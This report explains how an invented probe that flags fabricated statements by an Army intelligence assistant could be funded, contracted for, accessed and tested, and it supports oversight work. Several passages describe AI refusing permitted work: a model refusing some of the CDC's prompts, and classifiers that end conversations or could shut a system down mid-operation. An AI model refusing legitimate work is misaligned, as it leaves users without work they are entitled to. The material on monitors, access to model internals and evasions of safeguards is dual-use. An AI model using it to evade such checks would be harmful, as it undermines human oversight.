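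A program willing to use a method may also lack the type of funding needed to adapt it. In the invented case, the manager might have maintenance funds to keep the assistant running and procurement funds for licences, but no research funds to adapt an immature monitor to a classified network. DARPA could regard that work as product engineering, which isn't its job. Both offices could therefore agree that the monitor is useful and still correctly conclude that they aren't allowed to pay for the work.

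Upkeep is another obstacle. The student who wrote the code graduates, the postdoc takes a job at a company, and the professor applies for a grant to do something new, since universities and journals reward new methods rather than retraining old ones. Each new version of the model would require new activity data, new labels from analysts with security clearances, another choice of threshold and another test, so the monitor can't go a year or two without maintenance as ordinary research software can.

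The contractor may also have little incentive to add a monitor, because one that marks errors in the contractor's own product adds cost and gives the Army a running count of the product's faults. Some contractors would want the monitor as a selling point, but others would add it only if the contract required it.

### A timeline for the invented monitor

The American fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2029 begins in October 2028. The Army usually submits its spending plan to the Secretary of Defense in the summer, more than a year before the fiscal year starts. The Secretary's staff review the plan in the autumn, the president sends a budget to Congress early the next year, and Congress then decides on it.

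Suppose the laboratory's AI Forge project runs from December 2026 to the end of November 2027.

| Date | Step in the budget | State of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | | The project begins |
| Summer 2027 | The Army submits its plan for fiscal 2029 | Half finished, with a few early results |
| November 2027 | The Secretary's staff are reviewing that plan | The team demonstrates the monitor and its funding ends |
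| Early 2028 | The president requests money for fiscal 2029 | No funding |
| Summer 2028 | The Army submits its plan for fiscal 2030 | The Army can ask for money if an office wants the monitor |
| Early 2029 | The president requests money for fiscal 2030 | No funding |
| October 2029 | Fiscal 2030 begins | The first money for adoption |

The project finishes a few months too late for the fiscal 2029 plan, so the first ordinary budget that could pay for adoption is fiscal 2030's. The laboratory would wait 22 months. If the model's developer released a new version every four months, five would appear in that time, and the Army would have paid to adopt a monitor trained on a model the assistant no longer used.

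The wait could also be longer if the monitor had its own new budget line, because it would then have to wait for Congress to pass a full defense budget. Congress often hasn't passed one when the fiscal year begins, and it keeps the government open with a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally extends last year's funding and forbids new programs. Even well-known programs can be held up in Congress. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported such a delay for the program behind today's Maven Smart System, while the Pentagon was dividing that program up.

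One of two quicker ways is for the program manager to include the monitor in the plan that the Army submits in summer 2027, when the project is half finished. Money could then arrive in October 2028, 10 months after the project ends. But the manager would have to commit to the monitor based on early results, and would look foolish if it failed.

The manager could also pay for the monitor from the assistant's existing budget, perhaps in early 2028. This is the fastest way and avoids a new budget line. It works only if the monitor falls within what Congress has already funded the program to do, and the manager has enough of the right kind of money to spare. The laboratory therefore has good reason to look for this manager at the start of its project rather than after the final demonstration.

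The reforms of 2025 and 2026 improve some of these steps. In August 2025 the Pentagon abolished the joint process for military requirements, which often took two years or more, and gave most of the decisions back to the services. This would help a laboratory whose technology was meant for a new aircraft more than it would help the monitor, because the software pathway already let programs skip the joint process and start from a short statement of needs.

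The portfolio acquisition executives that the Pentagon introduced in November 2025 are more useful here. Each is responsible for a group of related programs and has more freedom to move effort and money between them. An executive in charge of Army intelligence software could take a modest sum from a delayed program and spend it on the monitor in fiscal 2028. Congress still limits how much the Pentagon can shift without permission, and a new executive told to deliver faster may choose not to spend spare money on a tool that finds errors.

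The same August 2025 reform set up a reserve to speed promising technology into use, but the Pentagon intends it for major problems that several services share. A monitor for a single assistant is unlikely to qualify. Congress also provides money annually and for stated purposes, so a project that needs its own budget line still follows roughly the same budget calendar.

### Two earlier programs

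DARPA funded research of this kind through its Explainable AI (XAI) program, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams, mostly from universities, built systems that could explain their decisions, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. Some systems analysed images or other data, and others controlled simulated vehicles or characters. Many of the image tools produced saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer.

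The teams tested their explanations on more than 12,000 people over the life of the program. Participants generally preferred systems that provided explanations, but it was less clear that the explanations helped them do a task better. For an explanation to help, participants had to find the task hard enough to need it, and an explanation that took too much effort to read could slow them down. A complicated alarm could likewise slow down an Army analyst with several hundred reports to get through.

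XAI produced a large body of published research and a collection of open-source software, the Explainable AI Toolkit. The software company Kitware developed the toolkit's saliency package further with CDAO funding, as part of a set of tools for testing military AI. The package is still publicly available. No program of record is clearly and publicly known to have built an XAI explanation tool into a fielded system, although classified programs may have done so.

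The second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began while XAI was still running and ended in 2024. It studied attacks in which an adversary alters a model's input to cause a mistake. Its teams worked on theory and defences, and built tools and materials for others to use. The contractor Two Six Technologies built Armory, a test platform that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions so researchers can compare them. IBM contributed the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library first released in 2018. MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the government, produced a set of photographs for testing image models, and Google researchers prepared teaching material.

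When GARD ended, DARPA passed the program's tools to the CDAO. IBM has since used CDAO funding to make a version of its toolbox for military testers. The original toolbox has an open-source community and is hosted by a foundation, so it didn't depend on GARD to survive.

The software that lasted from both XAI and GARD was open source, was backed by a company, and was used by the military as a testing tool rather than as a component of a fielded system. The obstacles described above help explain this pattern. The CDAO needed test tools and had money to pay for them, and one tool could serve many programs, so nobody had to write it into the requirement for a particular weapon. For a component, someone must establish the need, find the money and write the requirement again for every system it enters.

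Two programs are too few to show how often DARPA's research succeeds, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure. In 2015, GAO tried to calculate one from 150 programs that DARPA had completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, but couldn't because DARPA had defined and recorded transition too inconsistently. Any agency-wide percentage from those years is therefore suspect, though DARPA may keep better records now.

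GAO examined ten of the programs closely and identified four factors that helped. The most important were demand from the military or commercial buyers and a connection to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. It also helped if the researchers worked actively with the people who would take over the technology and achieved clear technical goals. Ten programs are too few to measure the effect of each factor, but only one of the four is about whether the technology worked, which is consistent with what happened to XAI and GARD.

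### AI Forge's chances

AI Forge follows directly from XAI and GARD, which shows DARPA's lasting interest in the subject. It has done more than many research programs to find out what the military wants. Chief AI officers helped choose the challenges, and GovSignals lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and the CDAO among the sponsors. A team that performs well could meet people from several of these organisations in a single year.

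DARPA can list a challenge that is not an approved requirement, and naming the US Army as a sponsor does not identify a program office with a contract and a budget. A chief AI officer may want better monitors but have no control over what the program manager for an intelligence assistant buys. The application includes a letter of endorsement from the university, but none from a military office that would use the result. At the end of the project, the team demonstrates its work to the governing council that selected it. If DARPA asked each team to bring a program manager to that demonstration, it would quickly learn which projects had a military program that might adopt their work.

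The list of sponsors does not include the operational test office, or any operational test agency under its own name. This is surprising because the lasting products of XAI and GARD were test tools, and several AI Forge challenges call for evidence that officials could use to certify a system. The CDAO is a sponsor under its new name, so the earlier route remains open, but the testers who would have to accept the evidence may not see it until the research is over.

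DARPA is aware of the transition problem and in June asked universities for evidence of successful transitions, including any technology that had entered a program of record. It also asked about their agreements with defense companies and with university-affiliated research centers, which are laboratories attached to universities that do long-term work for the Pentagon, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are similar organisations that outside institutions run for the government.

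Yet neither kind of center may take part in an AI Forge project, even as a subcontractor. Johns Hopkins and MIT both participate, so a professor at either could lead a project but couldn't pay engineers at their university's defense laboratory to work on it. Those engineers have security clearances, access to classified networks and long experience with program offices. They are the most likely to know how to take a monitor from level 4 to level 6.

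There are arguments for excluding the centers. They already receive steady government funding, and they might win much of the money in a program meant to bring new university groups into the field. Classified work would also fit poorly in a program of open research. Under the rule, a center can still take up the code when the project is over, but the handover then begins after the money has run out and the original team has started to break up.

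The rules are less restrictive for companies, which may join a team if Riverside approves. In the invented case, the laboratory could bring in the contractor that is building the assistant. The contractor's engineers would then know how the monitor worked before the project ended, and they could leave room for it in the assistant's design. The contractor might be more useful to the laboratory than any of the sponsors.

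AI Forge does not obviously provide for the upkeep of monitors. A university can apply again in later rounds, which DARPA expects to hold about every six months, but it has to propose research that fits the new challenges. Retraining last year's monitor for this year's model would probably not qualify. The second round's agenda adds an area called AI assurance, which includes the challenge of justifying trust in a system over time as conditions change. A team could study how to maintain monitors under that heading, but someone would still have to maintain them.

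### Adoption through companies and open source

The better argument for AI Forge is that the Army may not have to adopt the monitor itself, contrary to the assumption so far. If the company that develops the language model adopted the laboratory's method, the monitor could reach the Army as part of a product it was already buying. Nobody would need to write a separate requirement or create a new budget line, and there would be no 22-month wait.

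The developer is also best placed to maintain the probe. It holds the weights, knows when a new version is coming, and could routinely retrain the probe before each release. A company with millions of customers can spread the cost of labelling among them, whereas the Army would pay the whole cost for one assistant.

DARPA designed the program with this in mind. Its working hypothesis, according to the program page, is that sharing early research before companies compete over it can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. The companies gain access to university talent and better standing with national security customers. DARPA program manager Matthew Marge argues that the companies have the large models and computing power, the universities have the basic research and the students, and neither can easily do this work alone. Open-source release then lets anyone use the results without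 negotiating over patents, including a rival developer, the Army's contractor or a test agency.

DARPA says it has to fund these challenges because they offer companies no immediate commercial return, but it also hopes companies will take up the results. It argues that public money can remove the early risk and make later investment worthwhile. This is plausible if companies are holding back because they don't know whether a method works, but less so if the method has few potential customers. The monitor has a good chance of commercial adoption because many businesses would pay for summaries without made-up content, but few businesses need to stop an agent from carrying information between classification levels.

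The companies' commitment is also unclear. Eight attended the January workshop, but in June DARPA still described their participation in the forum as yet to come, and the list of participants GovSignals published in August included only government sponsors and universities. Companies might have joined since. If they don't join, the program will have a much weaker claim to offer a different route.

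A permissive licence also has a drawback for the Army, because it lets a company change the laboratory's code and keep the new version secret. The Army would then receive a monitor with training data, a threshold and an error rate chosen for the company's ordinary customers, and it might not be able to check any of them. A company that sells summaries to law firms and marketing departments may reasonably weigh missed errors against needless checks differently from an intelligence unit.

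Publishing the monitor's code doesn't give anyone access to a commercial model's internal activity. The Army's contractor could download the monitor for free and still be unable to connect it to the assistant, because that access depends on the contract with the model's developer.

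## What the contract must provide: access to the model and its safeguards

A university laboratory can download an open-weight model and freely read its internal activity, but when the Army buys a commercial model, it usually gets little more than the right to use it.

### From an open model to a purchased one

Suppose the laboratory developed its monitor on an open model, where its own code can copy the numbers the probe needs. A commercial model produces similar numbers, but on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The software on those servers normally discards the numbers and returns only text, so the laboratory has no place to add the code that would copy them.

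The laboratory can't transfer its finished probe from the open model to the commercial one either. A probe has one weight for every number in the list h. If the open model has 4,096 numbers per token at the chosen layer and the commercial model has 12,288, w·h is undefined. Even if the lists were the same length, the score would be meaningless, because each model develops its own internal patterns during training. The laboratory can reuse its method, but it has to fit a new w and b on activity from the model the Army is buying.

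Putting the model on a classified network does not solve the access problem. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling of 27 August in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives a good public description of such an arrangement. Once Anthropic delivers its model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Before anyone uses a new model for real work, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that resemble that work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. These behavioural tests require no access to the model's internals.

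### Levels of access

| Access | What the buyer gets | Methods it permits | Use with the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers, sometimes with the probability of each word | Behavioural analysis, confidence scores, permission limits | Testers edit a source report and count how often the summary changes |
| Written reasoning | The text the model writes before it answers | Review by a person or a second model | A reviewer checks whether the model noticed that a source was unclear |
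| Internal activity | The numbers at one or more layers during use | Probes, and autoencoders that someone has already trained | The monitor scores each statement |
| Weights | The model itself | Causal intervention, steering, circuit tracing, retraining | The laboratory tests whether the pattern its probe found causes the fault |
| Training records | Data sources, training steps, the developer's own tests | Tracing a fault to its origin, checking for leaked test material | Testers find out whether the model has already seen their test reports |

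Access to the weights includes access to internal activity, because anyone who can run the model on their own machines can record it. Access to the weights doesn't include the training records, which the developer keeps separately. Access to written reasoning is less dependable than it appears in the table, since some developers show customers only a summary.

Developers have good reasons to refuse the higher levels of access. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole product, and large amounts of data on the model's internal activity could help a rival build an imitation. Word probabilities are much easier to ask for, and in Roy and colleagues' small models they detected made-up statements better than probes did. A buyer who can get nothing else should at least get these probabilities.

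### Three arrangements for the invented monitor

The laboratory could ask the developer to build the probe into the software that runs the model. The assistant would then receive a score with each statement, and the activity would never leave the server. This takes some of the developer's engineering time but discloses very little. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security users, already has a similar safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't intervene in what the model does.

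Alternatively, a second model with open weights could read the finished summary together with its sources, and the laboratory would probe that model's activity instead of the commercial model's. *A Single Direction of Truth* used an observer model in this way. The Army would need only the commercial model's outputs, and the monitor would keep working when the vendor changed that model, although the monitor's error rate might change. But the observer receives only the text, so it can't use any trace of the fabrication that the commercial model's own activity might contain.

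The contractor could also build the assistant on an open model from the start. This gives everyone full access to the internals, but the summaries will be worse if the best open model is weaker than the commercial one.

The laboratory should try the observer first, because it requires no negotiation with the developer, which would be difficult. If a probe inside the commercial model then catches many more errors than the observer in a trial, the program manager has a reason to pay for access.

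### Terms to negotiate

The Army's contract is with the company that builds the assistant, and the model's developer is that company's supplier. The contractor's promises do not bind the developer, so the Army has to make the contractor repeat the access terms in its agreement with the developer. Procurement lawyers call this flowing a clause down. The Army should require this before it awards the contract, while several companies are still competing for it.

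The contract should name which testers may use each level of access, because a clause that admits only government employees would shut out support contractors and the university. Commercial licences often forbid customers to reverse engineer the product. A vendor's lawyer could reasonably read that as a ban on training a probe, so the contract should expressly permit probe training. Testers need access before the Army accepts the model, since the vendor has less reason to help them afterwards.

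**Logs.** For each summary, the log should keep the source reports, the summary text, the exact version of the model, the monitor's scores and what the analyst did about each flag. Deciding how much of the model's internal activity to save takes more thought, because the storage needed varies widely. At 2 bytes per number, a list of 12,288 numbers from a single layer takes about 25 kilobytes. Saving one list for each of 40 statements takes 1 megabyte a day, while saving one for every token in 300 reports of 500 tokens each takes 3.7 gigabytes. A clause that requires only "activity logs" could mean either, and the vendor will base its price on the larger amount.

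**Notice of changes.** Giving notice of changes to the model should be fairly easy on a classified network, because a delivered Claude model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it. Notice should also cover changes in how the model is run. For example, a cloud company might store the weights with fewer digits to save computing costs. The model's answers would look much the same, but its internal activity could shift enough to make a probe less accurate.

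Defense procurement rules give the government broad rights in software that it paid someone to develop. For commercial software, it normally accepts the vendor's usual licence. The monitor fits neither case neatly, since a university designed it, Army analysts labelled its examples, and the activity came from the developer's model. The Army should own the labels and test results and be free to give them to any test agency. The contract should also forbid the developer to train on the test reports, because training on them would inflate the model's test scores.

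The contract has to require incident reports in both directions. The developer can't see prompts on a classified network, so it won't learn that the assistant moved some trucks onto a bridge unless the Army reports it. Likewise, the Army won't know that the developer has found the same fault with another customer unless the developer reports it. The contract has to define an incident narrowly enough that people will read the reports. The definition might include any unsupported statement that reached a commander and any sudden change in how often the monitor raises a flag.

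**Running the monitor.** The developer is best placed to retrain the probe, but both it and the contractor would gain from a monitor that rarely raises a flag. The Army would not gain from this, but it has few people who could do the work. One reasonable division is for the developer to retrain the probe, the contractor to keep the software running, and the Army to set the threshold and withhold the final test set from both. The contract should price each retraining separately so that the work doesn't depend on goodwill.

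A small program may not get all of this. Access for testers and notice of changes matter most, because the Army can't pay to restore a model version the vendor has already withdrawn.

### Memorandum 11

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. President Trump signed it on 5 June, and it replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security.

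The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining that performance as circumstances vary, even outside the conditions the system was meant for. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, so the term is broader than the steering technique researchers use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary.

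This helps the laboratory because a program manager who wants to add the monitor to the assistant's requirements can now cite a presidential policy on monitoring. But the memorandum contains no thresholds, does not mention interpretability and gives testers no right to see a model's internals. A contractor could plausibly argue that an analyst who reads every summary already makes the assistant controllable. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review, and those methods may be more specific.

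*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* assesses the policy in separate essays by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen sees a real change because the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas the new policy brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. He adds that such a standard is only as good as the means of checking it. Horowitz sees more continuity than change and mainly doubts that the administration will carry out the accountability it describes.

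The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that people depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that kept a remote connection to the system would therefore be a problem even if it promised never to touch the system. It is unclear whether the exception for government approval covers only modifications or shutdowns as well. Nguyen takes it to cover both.

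Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including subcontractors. They can terminate for default, meaning that the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year for certain reasons, including testing. As worded, the termination clause would also apply to a company that kept delivering AI that nobody could control, though commentators have mostly read it as a response to Anthropic.

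### Safeguards that the vendor operates

Classifiers like those in Claude Fable 5.1 can end a conversation or pass it to a weaker model. On a fielded military system, they would give the developer the power to prevent use or degrade performance, which the memorandum prohibits. The developer could still supply the classifiers, but the government would have to control when they act.

The bar hinders a monitor that only records or flags much less, since such a monitor, like the hypothetical one here, takes nothing away from the analyst. But retraining it from outside might count as a material modification, and the Army would then have to approve the new version. In the contract, the Army could approve a defined set of changes in advance, such as refitting a probe, provided the new probe passes the Army's own test.

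Someone also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. The assistant could stop, or it could keep producing unchecked summaries. Under the memorandum, the vendor can't reserve this decision for itself. For a daily summary, the Army would probably want the assistant to continue, with a warning at the top of the page.

Refusals that come from a model's training are harder to classify, because they persist after delivery and can keep the user from doing the job even though the vendor isn't disabling anything. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a standard commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A military buyer should identify such refusals in testing and settle in the contract who may change them.

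Because of the bar, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault through its other customers can't correct the Army's copy overnight, as it would its own service. It has to tell the government and wait. But a unit in the middle of an operation knows that its software won't change without warning. The bar is probably the right choice for a military system, but only if somebody in the government reads the developer's notice promptly and has the authority to act on it.

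### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Its goal is to put the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. It also sets up a board that can waive requirements set by the Pentagon's own policies, but not those set by an act of Congress.

Thirty days is a short time for the laboratory. If it needs labels for 3,000 statements by the new model and each takes two minutes, the labeling will take 100 hours. Two analysts who can each spare 20 hours a week would finish in two and a half weeks, leaving about 12 days to fit the probe, choose a threshold and test the result. Any delay in getting access to the new model would shorten that time. The obvious remedy is a clause that gives the laboratory or the testers access before the public release, when the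 developer already has a finished model.

The target has a sound purpose, because without it military users would work with models that are a year or more out of date, and an older model may well fabricate more information than its successor. But the target measures only the days until a model is in use, so meeting it doesn't show that the monitor still works with that model.

The board's power to waive requirements matters more for software like the assistant than for a fighter aircraft. The board can't waive the main operational test of a major weapon program, because Congress has written it into law. But many of the protections for a smaller software purchase are Pentagon policy, which the board can waive, including the instruction that requires a test agency to accredit its automated tools. Waiving a policy would not cancel the vendor's duties under a signed contract. If the contract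 gives testers access to the model's internal activity, they keep that right even when the board has excused the program from using it, and a later program manager can decide to use it.

The strategy also requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" provision. That provision was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

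Until early 2026, Anthropic was an established supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage limits with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up all but two of the limits, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

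The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier may not add limits of its own. Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued on security grounds in a memorandum of 2 March that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit.

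Anthropic says that the military makes military decisions and that the company never objected to a particular operation. It kept the two limits because it judges Claude not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and because existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and offered several times to help it move to another supplier. The company also says that the limits exist only in the contract, because it has no technical means of enforcing them on a deployed model.

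On 27 February the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and each designation went to a different court.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation in August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. By then the Pentagon no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

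A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to exclude a company that refused these uses, and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The exclusion from military contracts stands until it does.

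The two limits would not have affected the hypothetical assistant, because Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the dispute could have ended the monitor. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and applied the ban to defense contractors too. If the assistant had run on Claude, the contractor would have had to replace the model in that time, and the laboratory would have had to start again with a new developer and negotiate access again. The observer arrangement would have needed only a new test to continue.

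Access to a model's internals is also a separate matter from limits on its use. A developer can accept every lawful use and still refuse to let anyone look inside its model, or it can restrict use and allow inspection. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The description applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. Better access would give the Pentagon more evidence about all of these models, although current methods are too weak to prove that a model has no hidden fault.

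### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would set some of these terms by law for the largest suppliers. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). Banks presents the bill mainly as a defence against insiders and foreign theft, and Gillibrand as a limit on the military's use of powerful AI.

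The companies would have to describe their security practices, disclose who has access to the weights, and report sabotage, evasions of safeguards and actions a model took without being prompted. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious weakness in a model or worrying behaviour after finding that the problem is material.

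The Army would learn more about its model's developer from these reports than most contracts now require. But the company that builds the assistant would probably fall below the $100 million threshold, so the rules wouldn't apply to it. The seven-day limit also leaves companies to judge when a problem has become material. The reported terms concern disclosure, so testers who wanted to run a probe would still need access through the contract.

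Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill since Vincent's report of 8 October. It may pass sooner as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. By August, in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks was already describing bipartisan language in that act that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats. It is unclear whether that language matches the October bill or covers only part of it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and they often drop provisions that appear in only one version.

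## Developmental testing: finding faults while the system is built

Testers first use their contractual access during developmental testing, when engineers can still change the system fairly cheaply. Besides the contractor and the Army Test and Evaluation Command, an Army program may have its own developmental testers, who run tests or review the contractor's data.

The program manager plans the testing around decisions, working with the chief developmental tester, the chief engineer and someone from the operational test agency to draw up a table of coming decisions and the test data each one needs. Early decisions include whether enough suitable data exists to build the system at all. Later ones include whether to release a version to users and whether the system is ready for operational testing. For the invented assistant, one row might be the decision to give the first version to a single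 intelligence unit, and the data would include the share of unsupported statements in trial summaries.

Contractor and government testers share data at this stage because neither can easily diagnose the system alone. The contractor has the logs, the code and the results from earlier versions, while the government has the users, realistic reports and knowledge of the mission. Sharing can be slow. Air Force officials told GAO that they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from a contractor. Officials at the Air Force Test Center also said that testers historically withheld their findings until they had signed the final report, which delayed repairs.

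### The Pentagon's guidebook

The main guidance for this work is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), written for government test teams. Its premise is that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers can measure an aircraft at a few speeds and estimate its performance in between, but they cannot reliably do the same with a machine learning model, because a small change in its input can change its output sharply.

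The first edition leaves most problems of generative AI to later editions and describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy". Army testers would therefore have to adapt advice written mainly for classifiers and similar models.

Most of the guidebook is advice, and its binding parts come from policies it cites. GAO notes that the Pentagon's test guidance is generally not binding.

| Subject | Requirement in a cited policy | Advice in the guidebook |
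|---|---|---|
| Data | Verify and validate the data throughout its life, and accredit it for a specific use | Check the labels, the coverage of the mission and signs of tampering |
| Model | Do the same for the model | Measure average and worst-case performance separately |
| Integrated system | Users can detect unintended consequences and shut down a misbehaving system | Add the AI in stages and test after each stage |
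| Human use | For autonomous weapons, commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Test with typical users and measure whether their trust matches the system's performance |
| Internal inspection | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed | Use explanation tools, and consider keeping diagnostic instruments after fielding |

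The guidebook takes its requirements for data and models from an instruction on modelling and simulation, which it applies to machine learning. Under that instruction, models and data must "undergo V&V" (verification and validation) "throughout their life cycles". For training data, verification means checking that the data is correct and usable, and validation means checking that it suits the mission. When the guidebook came out, the Pentagon had issued no official guidance on how to meet this requirement for data.

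The scope of another rule is also unclear. A directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires senior officials to review a program before development and again before fielding. In one passage of the guidebook these reviews apply to autonomous weapons, but in another they are "mandatory for all" programs that use AI. The directive's title supports the narrower reading, which would exempt the assistant.

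Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, and may reserve part of that for outside testers. A good score reveals little about new conditions if the test data is too similar to the training data, and a failure may teach the testers nothing if the data is too different. The Army can't apply most of this guidance to a commercial language model whose training data it has never seen, but it can apply it to the trial reports and to the labelled statements that train the monitor.

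**Model.** Testers should find out what the developer is trying to maximise. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose contractor earns more when it catches more attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. The guidebook also warns that a generic balanced score such as F1 is almost never the best target for a mission. Researchers often report F1 for monitors like the invented one.

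**Integrated system.** The guidebook covers designs in which a runtime monitor switches from an AI model to a more dependable fallback. Testers should check that the monitor detects unreliable output in time, that the switch works, and that the fallback can do the job. They should also check for new faults caused by combining these parts. In the invented assistant, the fallback is an analyst, so tests of the monitor must also cover the analyst's attention, fatigue and response time.

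Testers should assess training with representative soldiers rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews. The guidebook draws on a framework from the CDAO, which found no ready-made way to measure the effect of AI explanations on users. A laboratory that wants to show its monitor's explanations help analysts would have to design its own measure.

The guidebook's term for interpretability is "visibility", and its argument for it is a practical one. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so a model may pass by luck. They need evidence that it reaches its answers for good reasons if they want to predict how it will do elsewhere. The guidebook describes four diagnostic approaches:

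- Testers measure which parts of an input most affect the output.
- They fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to a particular case.
- They change an input in a way that should have a known effect, or none, and check the result. This is called metamorphic testing.
- They monitor the model while it runs, including its internal behaviour in some cases.

A probe belongs in the last group. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with edited prompts resemble metamorphic testing, so Army testers who copied them would be following existing official advice. The guidebook is less encouraging about explanation tools. In its discussion of people working with machines, it describes research on these tools as focused on users, "with limited applicability to test planning or diagnosis".

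### An image-recognition case

In this second invented example, the Army is developing a classifier that tells tanks from trucks in drone pictures. It is right 96% of the time on the contractor's test pictures, but at an Army trial it mistakes many tanks parked on concrete for trucks.

The testers pick 40 pictures, half of which the classifier got right, and make a saliency map for each one. The software covers random parts of a picture, runs the classifier on the altered copy and records its confidence that the vehicle is a tank. After many copies, it can calculate a value for each patch:

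importance = average confidence with the patch visible − average confidence with the patch covered

In a typical tank picture that the classifier got right, the turret scores 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08 and the ground behind the tank scores 0.88 − 0.41 = 0.47. That ground has track marks, and the testers suspect the classifier is recognising the marks instead of the tank.

A saliency map can't settle this, because a picture with a grey patch is unlike any in the training data, and because the map shows where the classifier is sensitive but not why. The classifier might be responding to the colour of the mud, for example. The testers therefore choose their next test cases to distinguish between the possible explanations. They photograph 100 vehicles in each of four combinations, all on the same soil, and keep all 400 pictures out of training. The contractor then retrains the classifier on more varied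 pictures, and the testers run both versions.

| Picture | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Tank beside track marks | 96 | 94 |
| Tank on unmarked ground | 58 | 91 |
| Truck beside track marks | 64 | 92 |
| Truck on unmarked ground | 97 | 95 |

The first version did badly whenever the marks and the vehicle didn't match, so the marks were a misleading cue. Retraining raised the number of correct classifications from 315 to 372 out of 400. But almost all of the contractor's original test pictures showed tanks beside track marks or trucks on unmarked ground. Retraining lowered accuracy on those two combinations from 96.5% to 94.5%, so a tester who had only the original pictures would have rejected the better classifier.

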